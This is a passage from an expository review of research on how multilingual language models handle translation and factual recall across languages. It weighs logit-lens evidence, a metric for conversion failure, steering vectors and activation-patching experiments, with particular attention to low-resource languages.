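Part of the difference may come from the procedure used to read the layers. An Amharic word usually takes many tokens, so the procedure needs many rounds, each of which can add a stray piece to a reading that began correctly. English words take fewer tokens. Also, when English is the target, the last layer's tokens support the English reading in the middle layers instead of disturbing it. It is unclear how much of the 32.9 points this explains, but it would make both intermediate accuracy and TLP for Amharic look lower than they are.

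### A larger model

Bafna and colleagues repeated the test on four language pairs with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Intermediate accuracy was about the same on average as in the smaller model, but final accuracy was consistently higher, so TLP fell, though it remained high. They suggest that the barrier may persist in larger models.

TLP falls slowly by construction, however, when intermediate accuracy stays the same. With intermediate accuracy fixed at 80 percent, the formula gives:

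| Final accuracy | TLP |
|---|---|
| 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 50% |

A model can therefore give twice as many correct answers and still have a TLP of 67 percent. The larger Llama's result is compatible with much better conversion. Four pairs are too few to show how much conversion would improve, and the test covers none of the much stronger models released since.

### How many of the correct readings are luck?

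The middle layers are held to a much looser standard than the output. For a Spanish source word, success in the middle layers means matching any accepted word in the other 35 languages, at any of nine layers. There are about 200 such words per concept, counting a word once for each language that shares it. The output has one chance to match the Marathi list, which averages 2.3 words. Every accidental match in the middle layers raises intermediate accuracy, and if the output is wrong, it also raises TLP. In the invented example, if 30 of the 200 supposed conversion failures were accidental matches, TLP would fall from 67 to 57 percent.

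Aya's poor Telugu results limit how many of its correct readings could be due to luck. The researchers used almost the same lists and the same layers for Telugu as for Spanish, and only 25 percent of the Telugu words had a correct reading. Accidental matches, meaning those unrelated to the source word, can't be more common than that, and they are probably much rarer, since Aya must understand some Telugu. Even if all 25 percent were accidental, and accidents were equally common with Spanish, Aya's true intermediate accuracy for Spanish would be about 79 percent, instead of the measured 85.

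A middle layer can also receive credit for copying the source word. The scoring excludes Spanish when Spanish is the source, but *gato* is also the Portuguese word for "cat", so a layer that merely repeats the Spanish word can be scored as correct in Portuguese. Körner and colleagues found that 4.4 percent of the word pairs in their nine-language test have the same spelling, and a coincidental match is more likely with 35 languages. Copying was also the main error of the 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained. It peaked at 53 percent of that model's mistakes and became less common as training went on.

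Hindi shares its script with Marathi and Nepali, so copied Hindi words can match as well. Telugu is the only language in the study written in Telugu script, so a copied Telugu word can't match anything. Llama's 69 percent intermediate accuracy from Telugu must therefore come from something other than copying. Its average TLP from Telugu was still 52.1 percent, which is lower than the figures for Spanish but harder to attribute to copying.

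Words with several senses can also produce false matches, because the lists include alternative meanings. If the source word is the Spanish for "light" from a lamp, a German reading that means "not heavy" could count as correct. The June version reports no baseline that scores each reading against the words for a different concept. Such a baseline would estimate how often unrelated words match by accident, though it would not catch copies or wrong senses.

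Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used a comparable control in a different experiment. They copied an internal state from a prompt that the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 handled well into a prompt in another language that the model handled badly. Accuracy on a four-option reading test reached 71 percent when the copied state came from the same question, but stayed at about 26 percent, close to guessing, when it came from a different question.

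In their control, a state from an unrelated sentence could switch a translation into English just as effectively as one from the matching sentence. The switch appeared one layer before the content had any measurable influence. An English word in a middle layer may therefore reflect a general default to English. It is evidence that the model represents the concept only if it is the right English word, which Bafna and colleagues require in their scoring.

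The logit lens can also miss correct answers, so measured intermediate accuracy may be too low for some words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes a Llama model that named the right capital city 88 percent of the time after researchers added a fixed vector to its internal state, although the logit lens found the right answer only 5.6 percent of the time.

### Short lists for low-resource languages

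Exact matching creates a bias that is harder to dismiss because it is strongest in the languages of most interest. These are the average numbers of accepted words per concept in some of the lists:

| Target language | Accepted words per concept |
|---|---|
| Russian, Romanian | 12.9 |
| German | 9.8 |
| Portuguese | 8.6 |
| Marathi | 2.3 |
| Swahili | 1.7 |
| Catalan, Yoruba | 1.4 |
| Nepali | 1.1 |
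| Amharic | 1.0 |

If a model answers with a good synonym, that word will usually be on the German list but not on the Nepali one. An inflected form can be marked wrong for the same reason. Each such answer counts as a conversion failure, because the middle layers have already been counted as correct using the longer lists of other languages. Part of the apparent difference between high- and low-resource languages must therefore come from Google Translate offering fewer alternatives for low-resource languages. Aya's highest TLP, for Spanish to Catalan, looks especially doubtful because the two languages are so close and the Catalan list is so short.

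The size of the distortion depends on how many correct answers the lists reject. If 40 of the 200 conversion failures in the invented example were valid synonyms, final accuracy would rise from 25 to 35 percent and TLP would fall from 67 to 62 percent. If 100 were valid, TLP would fall to 50 percent. The lists would therefore have to be very poor to overturn the main result, but a few rejected synonyms could easily change the ranking of languages with similar scores.

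Bafna and colleagues inspected the lists themselves, and speakers of Polish and Turkish rated 100 words each on a scale from 1 to 4. The Polish lists scored 3.9 for how well they covered the senses of a word and 3.8 for whether the translations were plausible. The Turkish lists scored 3.4 and 3.7. These ratings are good, but both languages have long lists and plenty of text. A similar check by speakers of Marathi, Nepali and Yoruba would be more useful, because the lists and Google's translations are likely to be weakest for those languages.

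### A word the model never learned

Suppose a model understands Spanish perfectly and has never seen a word of Marathi. It would have a correct reading for every Spanish word but give no correct Marathi answer, so its TLP would be 100 percent. This would count as a conversion failure, although the model would know no Marathi words for the late layers to produce.

When final accuracy is close to zero, TLP is almost equal to intermediate accuracy. Llama's TLP of 91.1 percent for Spanish to Marathi implies that some correct reading existed for at least 91 percent of the words. This largely reflects how well Llama understands common Spanish words. It doesn't show whether Llama knows the Marathi words but fails to produce them, or never learned them. If it knows them, it might only need a better way to retrieve them, but if it doesn't, it needs Marathi text or a dictionary.

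Some indirect evidence comes from supplying models with vocabulary. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models, among them Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, up to 300 dictionary words and a few example texts before asking them to write. In Minangkabau, an Indonesian language that they class as low-resource, the share of output words missing from the dictionary was 37 percent with only an instruction, 22 percent with examples, and 6 percent with examples and words. The last drop is partly automatic, because the supplied words came from the same dictionary the researchers used for scoring.

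Native speakers' ratings avoid this problem, but they were mixed. On a scale from 1 to 5, the fluency of five-word sentences in Minangkabau rose from 3.9 with examples alone to 4.3 with the word list. In Javanese, which the study also classes as low-resource, it fell from 4.3 to 3.7. A word list can improve a model's writing in a language it has barely learned, but it can also worsen its writing in one it has learned better. Neither result shows whether the model had never learned the missing words or had learned them but could not produce them.

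### From words to sentences

When a model translates a single common word, it can fail in few ways other than misunderstanding the word or not producing its equivalent. Conversion may account for a smaller share of failures in tasks where the answer itself is hard to find. Bafna and colleagues do not extend their claim to all tasks, and they note that worked examples in the prompt or task-specific training could change the result.

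They also applied the same readings to a few whole sentences, including a French one about whether the speaker's three minutes had already begun. When the target language is Chinese, the layer 25 reading starts with the English words "my three minutes already" and continues partly in Chinese. By layer 29 only "minute" is still in English, and the final output is entirely Chinese. In a German example, the reading at an earlier layer ends with "know know", which repeats the English verb at the end, where the German sentence has its verb.

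These sentences look like a gradual change from English to the target language, but they are difficult to score. The model has already produced the beginning of the Chinese sentence, so the Chinese words in a middle layer may partly continue that text. It is also unclear which concept would be correct halfway through a sentence, since a model might determine the whole meaning before it starts or work it out phrase by phrase. The target language may also require a concept earlier or later than English does. All of the published sentence examples have Chinese or German as the target, so they don't show how the process goes wrong in a low-resource language.

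## Factual questions: the answer found in English and lost in the language asked

Answering a factual question, unlike translating a word, also requires the model to recall the answer. A model asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada can therefore fail to recall Ottawa, before it has an answer to put into Chinese.

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) nevertheless identify conversion as the main point of failure. In one example, they ask the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA2 this same question in Chinese. The logit lens gives "Ottawa", in English, late in the computation, but the model then outputs the Chinese name for Toronto.

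### The ranks of two answers

The researchers built KLAR, a set of questions on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. The facts are of 20 kinds, such as capitals, official languages and manufacturers. Each prompt is a question followed by "The answer is:", so the answer should come next. They left out kinds of question with several right answers, such as which country borders another.

They tested LLaMA2 in 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M, a much smaller model with less English in its training text, in seven. They counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right, because a wrong answer can start with the same token as the right one. When asked in Chinese, for example, BLOOM placed Antarctica's Vinson Massif in South America, and the Chinese names of the two continents share a first token.

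Wang and colleagues used the logit lens at every layer to rank the right answer in the target language and its English equivalent by probability among all tokens in the vocabulary. When the model's final answer was right, both versions began to rise in rank at about layer 12 of 32 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 of 24 in BLOOM. They rose together until layer 28 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 in BLOOM, after which the English answer fell while the target-language answer kept rising.

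The internal states changed at the same layers. Between layers 12 and 28 of LLaMA2, states for the same fact in two languages stayed close together, while states for two different capitals moved apart. The shared part of the state therefore included the answer, not only the fact that the question asked about a capital. After layer 28, the states for the two languages separated.

Even when the final answer was wrong, the right answer rose on average in the middle layers, in both English and the target language. A wrong answer in the target language then overtook it in the last few layers. Conversion failures would produce this pattern, but the curves are averages, and the paper doesn't report how many individual errors follow them. The comparison also covers only facts that the model got right when asked in English, so it leaves out facts the model had never learned. The individual cases the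 paper plots are all questions about capitals.

In the Toronto example, the model correctly wrote the Chinese name of the wrong city, so it did not garble the word for Ottawa. It may have recalled both cities, Ottawa from English training text and Toronto from Chinese text that often mentions it together with Canada. If so, the error was partly one of recall, even though it became visible only at the end.

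### A shortcut past the last layers

If the last layers cause the errors, skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a single linear formula, which estimates the final state from the state after layer n:

estimated final state = W · h_n + b

W is a matrix that describes how small changes in h_n change the final state. The researchers averaged it over 25 correctly answered questions of each kind and multiplied it by a scaling factor chosen separately for each language. The vector b is the average of what W leaves unexplained. Each language has one W and one b for all kinds of question. The model runs normally up to layer n, applies the formula, and then uses its output matrix as usual. The shortcut skips only two layers in LLaMA2, where n is 30, and three in BLOOM, where n is 21.

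On all KLAR facts, average accuracy rose from 71.47 to 76.08 percent in LLaMA2's 12 languages and from 43.24 to 51.67 percent in BLOOM's seven. Some of this gain may come from tuning, since the researchers picked the scaling factors that gave the highest accuracy and then reported scores on all of KLAR, including the questions they had used to compute W and b.

English is a useful control because an answer already in English needs no conversion. The last column gives the reduction in errors as a share of the original errors.

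| Model and language | Original accuracy | With shortcut | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, English | 81% | 85% | 20% |
| LLaMA2, Japanese | 63% | 70% | 20% |
| LLaMA2, Chinese | 54% | 61% | 16% |
| LLaMA2, Korean | 62% | 67% | 13% |
| BLOOM, English | 47% | 58% | 21% |
| BLOOM, Chinese | 36% | 44% | 13% |
| BLOOM, Arabic | 32% | 38% | 9% |

The shortcut evidently corrects something in the last layers, but most of what it corrects doesn't seem specific to changing language. It corrected about as large a share of LLaMA2's errors in English as in any other language, and a larger share of BLOOM's errors in English than in any other. LLaMA2 gained about twice as many percentage points in Chinese and Japanese as in English, which seems to support conversion as the explanation, but it also had many more errors to correct in those languages.

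BLOOM's results by type of question support the same conclusion. Its accuracy on questions about continents rose from 19 to 56 percent, while its accuracy on most other types rose by 4 to 12 points. There are only a few continents, so a formula that merely pushed the model towards naming one would improve accuracy considerably.

### Translating the middle-layer word

A more direct way to use an answer in a middle layer is to read and translate it. Wang and colleagues took the token that the logit lens ranked first at about the layer where the shortcut begins, translated it with Google Translate, and compared the result with the right answer. The translations scored only 13.93 percent with LLaMA2 and 15.68 percent with BLOOM. One would expect a far higher score if LLaMA2 had already found most of the answers in English and merely failed to express them.

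The translation of single tokens, which the researchers blame for the low scores, can be only part of the explanation. It is a real problem, because a token may be no more than "Ott", which no translation program can do much with. But even in English, where the token needed no translating, LLaMA2 scored 43 percent by this method, against 81 percent when it answered normally. It scored 28 percent with Spanish prompts, 1.7 percent with Chinese and 0.1 percent with Japanese.

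The choice of layer probably matters as well. By layer 30 of LLaMA2, the English answer has been becoming weaker for two layers. The state may already favour a fragment of a Chinese or Japanese character, which the translation program would turn into nonsense. A low score on this test is therefore compatible with a high rate of correct English answers at earlier layers, such as layer 25.

The top-ranked token is a poor record of what a state contains. Starting from the same layer of LLaMA2, the linear formula led to the right answer 76 percent of the time. This is partly unsurprising, since the formula imitates two layers that already gave the right answer in 71 percent of cases. But the only input to those layers was also this state at the final position, plus information from earlier positions. Any count of conversion failures will depend on which layers the researchers read and how strictly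 they define a match. Bafna and colleagues used a much more generous procedure, assembling whole words and accepting a match at any of nine layers.

### How often the right English answer was there

Lu and colleagues provide a count, which the rank curves do not. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model, on 477 facts of ten kinds in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The prompts were unfinished sentences, such as "The main religion in Thailand is", with no worked examples. The model answered 21.3 percent of the 2,385 non-English prompts correctly.

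In 21.7 percent of the errors, the right English answer ranked first at layer 21. This measure resembles TLP, the share of failures attributed to conversion in the word-translation tests, but it covers only one layer and counts only English answers. By this measure, conversion explains about a fifth of the errors, and most of the rest go wrong earlier.

The result depends strongly on the layer. Using the paper's counts for the same 2,385 prompts, one can calculate the share of errors in which the right English answer ranked first at each layer:

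| Layer | Share of errors with the right English answer |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12% |
| 21 | 22% |
| 22 to 25 | 23% to 25% |
| 26 | 51% |
| 27 | 43% |

If a right answer at any earlier layer is enough to count an error as a conversion failure, at least half of the errors would qualify. It is hard to know how seriously to take the jump at layer 26. Lu and colleagues accepted a token if it appeared anywhere inside the right answer, so a single letter could match by accident. The model may instead have been about to give the right answer in English, which would be language confusion and therefore a real conversion failure. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

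The 78.3 percent figure also overstates failures of recall. At layer 21, the right English answer did not rank first for 123 of the 508 prompts that the model went on to answer correctly. In those cases, either the lens failed to detect the answer or the model reached it without passing through English. For some of the wrong answers too, the fact must have been present in a form that the lens did not show.

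Part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues comes from which errors are counted. On the test half of the data, Llama-3.2-3B answered only 61 percent of the English prompts correctly, so many of its errors in Japanese or Korean concern facts it couldn't produce in English either. If it missed all of those facts in the other languages too, and every conversion failure concerned a fact it could produce in English, then conversion at layer 21 would account for about 43 percent of the errors on facts it could produce in English. That is the highest share these numbers allow, double the headline figure but still less than half.

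### Translation on request

Lu and colleagues next tested whether the model was bad at translating. They gave it the English answers, with prompts such as "Please translate this word into Spanish", followed by "mammal". It translated 56.1 percent correctly, whereas it had answered 21.3 percent correctly in the recall task. They conclude that the model can translate but does not fully use this ability when it recalls a fact.

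The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the model has to find the answer in the recall prompt but is given it in the translation prompt. A fairer figure is the conversion success rate, the share of prompts with the right English answer at layer 21 that also had the right final answer. Across all 2,385 prompts, this was 385 out of 792, or 49 percent. That is only 7 points below the 56.1 percent for translation, although the answers the model recalls may be easier to translate.

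The 56.1 percent also sets a limit on what better conversion could achieve. Even when given the English word, the model failed on more than two-fifths of the answers in well-resourced languages. Some of the apparent conversion failures in recall therefore probably involve words the model could not have translated.

There is some evidence that recall and translation use different mechanisms. Both rely mainly on layers 22 to 27, but the patterns of neuron activity there had an average cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 would mean the same pattern. This led the researchers to try to make the model's activity during recall more like its activity during translation.

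### A vector for conversion

They did this with a steering vector, a fixed vector that one adds to an internal state to push the model towards a behaviour. Their translation difference vector at a given layer is

v = average state on translation prompts − average state on recall prompts

Both averages use the state at the last token and cover all the languages and kinds of fact in the training split. Subtracting one from the other cancels out what the two kinds of prompt have in common, so v should mostly reflect the difference between translating and recalling. The researchers then add v to the state at the last token of a new recall prompt and let the remaining layers run as normal. Layer 21 worked best on a validation set. Vectors made separately for each language did about as well, so v seems to carry a general instruction to translate rather than a push towards a particular language,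 such as Korean.

Conversion success rose from 39.56 to 67.74 percent, a plain average over the five languages other than English on the test half of the data. The table also gives the final accuracy with this vector, with a second vector that targets recall, and with both.

| Language | Conversion success, original | With translation vector | Accuracy, original | With translation vector | With recall vector | With both |
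|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0% | 67% | 2% | 25% | 36% | 42% |
| Japanese | 34% | 58% | 6% | 19% | 31% | 34% |
| Korean | 40% | 69% | 10% | 24% | 29% | 29% |
| Spanish | 50% | 64% | 36% | 41% | 54% | 53% |
| French | 72% | 81% | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |

Chinese accounts for nearly half of the average rise in conversion success because it started at zero. Without Chinese, the average still rose from 49 to 68 percent. About 18 percent of the French and Spanish answers are spelled exactly as in English, but the gain was still 17 points when Lu and colleagues removed these easy cases.

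But the vector did more than repair conversion. The share of Japanese prompts with the right English answer at layer 21 doubled, from 12 to 24 percent. Japanese accuracy rose by 13 points, but the rise in conversion success from 34 to 58 percent would have added only about 3 points if that share had stayed at 12 percent. Before the intervention, the top-ranked token was often nonsense, such as "WHAT", and adding the vector replaced it with a sensible answer. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making clear that the prompt calls for a short, definite reply.

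### A vector for recall

The second vector acts much earlier. When a model completes an English sentence about Thailand's main religion, at the last position the word "religion" tends to appear before "Buddhism", as though the model first identified the type of answer. At layer 16, this happened for 43 percent of English prompts and 33 percent of non-English prompts. Lu and colleagues suspected that the weaker signal led to weaker recall.

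Prompts with five worked examples strengthen this signal. The researchers therefore averaged the model's states at the last token over many such prompts, again across all languages and kinds of fact. They doubled this average and added it at layer 3 to prompts without examples. The share of Japanese prompts with the right English answer at layer 21 rose from 12 to 50 percent, and the Chinese share rose from 18 to 42 percent.

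The recall vector raised average accuracy outside English from about 20 to 39 percent, while the translation vector raised it to 31 percent. Using both gave 41 percent, so once recall has improved, the translation vector adds only about 2 points on average, although it adds 6 in Chinese. The recall vector was not designed to improve conversion, but it also raised conversion success to 61 percent. An answer that the model recalls more firmly may be easier to convert, which would make it harder to assign each error to a single step.

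In another experiment, the researchers switched off the five attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, that mattered most for each kind of fact in English. This considerably damaged the answers that the model had got right in other languages but had almost no effect on those it had got wrong. The model was apparently not using its English recall mechanism on the questions it failed, which suggests a fault well before the late layers. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports a related improvement from a simpler change, adding the English name of the subject to the question. If adding "Thailand" helps a model that has just read the country's name in Japanese, part of the difficulty lies in connecting the Japanese name with what the model has learned about the country.

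Five worked examples in the prompt did better than either vector, so neither vector is an obvious practical choice. Both are mainly useful as evidence that the model already had the ability. The vectors beat a method that has the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. That method fails when a mistake in an early step affects the later ones. For example, when asked in Chinese which language *Notre-Dame de Paris* was written in, the model translated the title as the name of the cathedral and answered Latin.

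On another data set, KLAR, the two vectors together improved results in 11 of 12 languages, all except Catalan. They also helped in most languages with Qwen-2.5-3B, a model from another developer.

### Training for the same answer in every language

In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained and tested two seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5, on 58,807 facts from the database Wikidata, each available as a four-option question in 12 languages. OLMo 2 had previously learned mostly from English text, and Qwen 2.5 from a wider mix of languages. The researchers class Swahili, Bengali and Indonesian as low-resource, though OLMo 2's score in Indonesian before the study's training was close to its score in German.

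The paper's layer-by-layer ranks repeat the earlier pattern in just two examples, one Spanish and one Chinese. In the Spanish example, "London" ranked high in OLMo's later layers while "Londres" stayed low. After training with one of the methods below, the target-language word overtook the English one. The paper shows no such ranks for the three low-resource languages.

They compared four methods:

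- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the right answers in each language independently.
- DCO trains it to distribute probability over the possible answers in the same way in every language.
- CM-Align treats the model's behaviour in English as the standard that the other languages should match.
- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each question in all 12 languages, eight times over. It receives 1 point for each right answer, loses half a point for a reply that is not among the options, and gets a bonus point if all 12 answers are right. In this version, the training concentrates on facts that the model gets right in some languages and wrong in others.

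The table shows the original accuracy and then the change in percentage points. The KLAR columns cover the seven languages that also occur in the training data.

| Method | PolyFact, three low-resource languages, OLMo | Same, Qwen | KLAR, OLMo | KLAR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 37.5% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 47.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +3.7 | +5.8 | +1.3 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +2.0 | +5.8 | +6.3 | −0.6 |
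| CM-Align | +1.1 | +1.8 | +11.8 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | +1.4 | +3.4 | +8.4 | +9.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the best or joint best results on multiple-choice questions in the low-resource languages, but it did little for answers the model had to write itself. On written answers, CM-Align helped the English-centred model most, and GRPO helped the multilingual model most. Neither test measures whether these methods help a model write facts in Swahili, Bengali or Indonesian, because KLAR, which requires written answers, does not include those languages, and PolyFact, which includes them, only requires the model to recognise the answer.

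Scores also vary widely among the low-resource languages that are averaged together. GRPO raised OLMo's score in Indonesian from 52 to 56 percent, but its Swahili score barely changed from 34 percent and its Bengali score stayed at 26 percent, about what guessing would give. Before GRPO, OLMo did better in Swahili than in Chinese or Japanese, where it scored 28 percent. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet and can often keep the English spelling of a name, so in a test made up largely of names, the script may matter more than the amount of training text.

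Von Rad and colleagues found that the model's most common failure was an incoherent answer, such as a random number, a mixture of languages or the word "what". Most of the improvement from GRPO came from removing these answers rather than from better conversion. Among the remaining errors, the model tended to give the right answer in English when the target language used the Latin alphabet, which is a clear failure to switch language. For languages in other scripts, it more often gave a wrong fact in the right language. The researchers attribute those errors to weak links between the model's knowledge and the target language, but they could just as well come from poor recall.

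### More parallel text

Translated text might help, since it shows a model which words in different languages mean the same thing. Von Rad and colleagues tested this with continued pretraining (further training of a finished model on raw text). They used about 235 million tokens of parallel text, mostly transcripts of TED talks in several languages, and added English–Swahili and English–Bengali sentence pairs.

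The extra training made written answers worse. On the KLAR languages that occur in the training data, OLMo's score fell by 7.5 points and Qwen's by 8.8. On the multiple-choice questions, OLMo's score barely changed, while Qwen's fell by 5.2 points in the high-resource languages and 2.7 in the low-resource ones.

The researchers suggest that translated talks contribute few new facts and disturb the way the model answers. If so, a model like Qwen, whose languages are already well aligned, would gain little from them and could get worse. The English scores support the idea of a general disturbance. Qwen's accuracy on English KLAR questions fell from 76 to 57 percent, and a failure to convert answers from English into another language cannot explain that drop. It may be partly due to the training passages, which put the same content in several languages one after another. The model may have learned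 to continue a passage with a translation when it should have stopped after a short answer.

Swahili was a partial exception. OLMo's score on the multiple-choice questions rose from 34 to 38 percent with parallel text alone. Qwen scored 49 percent with parallel text followed by supervised fine-tuning, up from 40 percent with fine-tuning alone. So parallel text can help a model recognise a fact in a language it has seen little of, even while it lowers the average score. Whether it also helps the model write the fact in that language is unknown. This experiment changed the whole model, and training only selected layers might avoid some of the damage.

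### From Japanese to Yoruba

The first two studies are mostly about well-resourced languages. Lu and colleagues based their main figures on Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. Wang and colleagues included Catalan, Hungarian and Ukrainian, which have less text. But LLaMA2 did almost as well in Catalan as in Spanish, and it did worst in Chinese. Distance from English, in script and vocabulary, seems to explain these results better than scarcity of text does.

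The order of events probably carries over to low-resource languages. In word translation into Marathi, a well-resourced language also appeared before the target language, and there is no obvious reason why a recalled answer should behave differently from a translated one. The share of errors due to conversion is much less likely to carry over. A model trained on little Yoruba text will have more trouble understanding the question and will also lack more of the words for the answer, so that share could be higher or lower than in Japanese. Steering vectors may also achieve less, because they can only strengthen an ability the model already has.

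Recall itself may fail more often when a language has little text about the subject. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested whether facts a model had learned in English were available in Persian after the relevant names had been removed from its Persian training text. On one measure, accuracy in Persian was 24.4 percent, below the test's floor of 26.0 percent. Persian is not a low-resource language by most standards, but the experiment imitates a language in which nobody has written about a given person or place.

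*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from low-resource languages. It tested eight models on 100 questions about population and health statistics in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. One test asked the question in a Nigerian language but requested the answer in English, so the models didn't have to convert the answer into the Nigerian language. On facts about Nigeria, this changed average accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.9 points, so expressing the answer was evidently not the obstacle. However, the models averaged only 20 percent on these facts when asked in English, so making the answer easier to express could have improved accuracy very little.

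The same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States show the loss more clearly, because the models answered more of them correctly in English. Average accuracy was about 50 percent in English and 27 percent in Yoruba. The researchers did not repeat the answer-in-English test on these facts, but most of the answers are numbers, and digits need almost no conversion, so most of the loss probably comes from failing to understand the question or recall the figure. The loss varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of their British and American knowledge in the Nigerian languages, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third.

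## Whether a word read from a middle layer is the concept the model uses

The evidence for conversion failure in word translation and factual recall depends heavily on the logit lens, which may decode a state incorrectly or find a word that the later layers never use. To find out what those layers use, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes.

### Where the logit lens goes wrong

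The lens multiplies a middle state by the output matrix as if the remaining layers would add nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured the resulting error in GPT-Neo-2.7B by averaging each token's probability over many texts, once from the lens and once from the model's final output. In most layers, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. Roughly, the lens gave the tokens that the model usually predicts only a sixteenth to a thirty-second of the probability they have in the final output. On the same measure, two models from another family differed from each other by less than 0.01 bits, although one was 75 times the size of the other.

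Averaging over many texts cancels out the effect of any single text, so the lens must be biased towards certain tokens whatever the text. In a multilingual model, these are likely to include English tokens, because they are frequent and many are whole words.

A preference for whole tokens probably doesn't fully explain the English words, because they appear more often in some models than in others. *Getting More from Less* (2024) reports no English in the middle layers of Qwen1.5, a model family not centred on English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* finds English words least often in Aya-23-35B and most often in Gemma-2-27b, and suggests that the amount of multilingual training text explains the difference. Whole English tokens are common in all of these models' vocabularies, so the preference should have produced English words in all of them.

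The first token of a word can also be ambiguous between languages. For example, "An" is a common token in English, French and German. To avoid this problem, Wendler and colleagues left out words that begin with the same token as their English translation, and *Getting More from Less* used only Chinese, Japanese and Russian for its lens tests. The problem is harder to avoid in low-resource languages that use the Latin alphabet and have borrowed many English words.

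The lens hardly works in some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and the small OPT-125M, the lens's top-ranked token was often the most recent input token. BLOOM is one of the two models that Wang and colleagues used for their factual questions, so its answers may appear late partly because the lens works poorly on it.

Nor does a clear reading have to matter to the output, as the poor score of Wang and colleagues' translated middle-layer words suggests.

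### The tuned lens and Patchscopes

Belrose and colleagues traced part of the problem to drift, meaning that the model represents the same information differently at different depths. Their tuned lens corrects for this before it applies the output matrix:

tuned lens(h_i) = logit lens(A_i · h_i + b_i)

The matrix A_i converts the state after layer i into the form that the final layer uses, and the vector b_i approximates what the skipped layers add on average. Training adjusts both to make the reading match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens was much less biased than the plain one, and it gave sensible predictions in GPT-Neo before layer 21, where the plain lens had failed. Belrose and colleagues also erased the directions in the model's states that most influenced the tuned lens. These directions tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's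 output too, so the lens was picking up information that the model used.

The tuned lens is unsuitable for studying how a model converts a concept into a word, though, because it is trained to predict the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues rejected it for this reason. If a model represents the concept "cat" but is going to write the Marathi word for "dog", a perfect tuned lens would show the word for "dog" as soon as the error was predictable, and "cat" would not appear.

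Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use the model to decode its own state. In the simplest version, they write an unrelated prompt that repeats each of a few random words and ends with a placeholder. They replace the placeholder's state with the one they want to read, and the remaining layers continue the pattern. The method needs no training and isn't limited to what one multiplication by the output matrix can express. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, it predicted the final output better than either lens from layer 10 onward. In the first ten layers, it did no better than the logit lens.

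A Patchscope can also give an answer of several tokens. With a prompt for a description, it decoded the state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" as "Country in the United Kingdom" in the first two layers, and as a description of Diana by layer 6. This could help with languages whose words break into many tokens, because the logit lens handles such words badly.

The drawback is that the remaining layers may add knowledge that the state doesn't contain, so a correct answer shows only that the model can get from the state to the word. For studying conversion, this can be an advantage. If the state from a failed Marathi translation produced "cat" in an English prompt, the concept would be in a form that the late layers can use, at least for English.

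### Changing the language without changing the concept

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Their main example, with the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, works as follows:

1. A donor prompt shows five German words with their Italian translations and then the German word for "book". The right answer is *libro*.
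2. A receiving prompt shows five French words with their Chinese translations and then the French word for "lemon". The right answer is the Chinese word for "lemon".
3. The researchers run both prompts. At one chosen layer, they overwrite the state at the last position of the receiving run with the corresponding state from the donor run.
4. The remaining layers of the receiving run continue as normal, and the researchers record the probabilities of "lemon" and "book" in Chinese and Italian.

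They repeated this for each of the 32 layers, numbered from 0, with 200 pairs of prompts. The most probable answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copied state | Answer of the receiving run |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 16 onward | "Book" in Italian |

Up to layer 11, the last position contains nothing specific to either translation, so the copy changes nothing. From layer 12, it contains the requirement to answer in Italian, which replaces the requirement to answer in Chinese. The concept has not reached the last position yet, so the later layers still get "lemon" from the French word earlier in the prompt. Around layer 16, the last position contains the concept too, so copying the state also transfers "book".

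"Lemon" in Italian is the important result, because it wasn't the answer to either prompt. The researchers had replaced the language and left the concept alone, which suggests that the model handles the two separately. This result doesn't prove that the concept is independent of language, because the model might keep a specifically French "lemon" and use a separate mechanism to translate it into Italian.

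To test this, Dumas and colleagues took the states for "book" from prompts in five different language pairs, averaged them, and inserted the average at the position of the French word for "lemon". Suppose that each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part. Then

average state = concept part + average of the language parts

If the states share a concept, averaging them should preserve it, and the model should still be able to write "book" in Chinese. If they contain five different language-specific concepts, the average shouldn't represent any of them clearly. Averaging made the correct Chinese word more probable than using a state from a single language pair. Averaging over five prompts in the same language pair brought no such gain. The improvement also appeared in five other models, including Llama-2 70B and Aya-23-8B.

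The later layers used the averaged state, which is much stronger evidence for a shared concept than an English word in the logit lens. When Dumas and colleagues decoded the donor states with a Patchscope, "book" appeared in Italian from layer 16. The logit lens usually shows English first in Llama-2, but this does not mean that the state lacks information about the target language.

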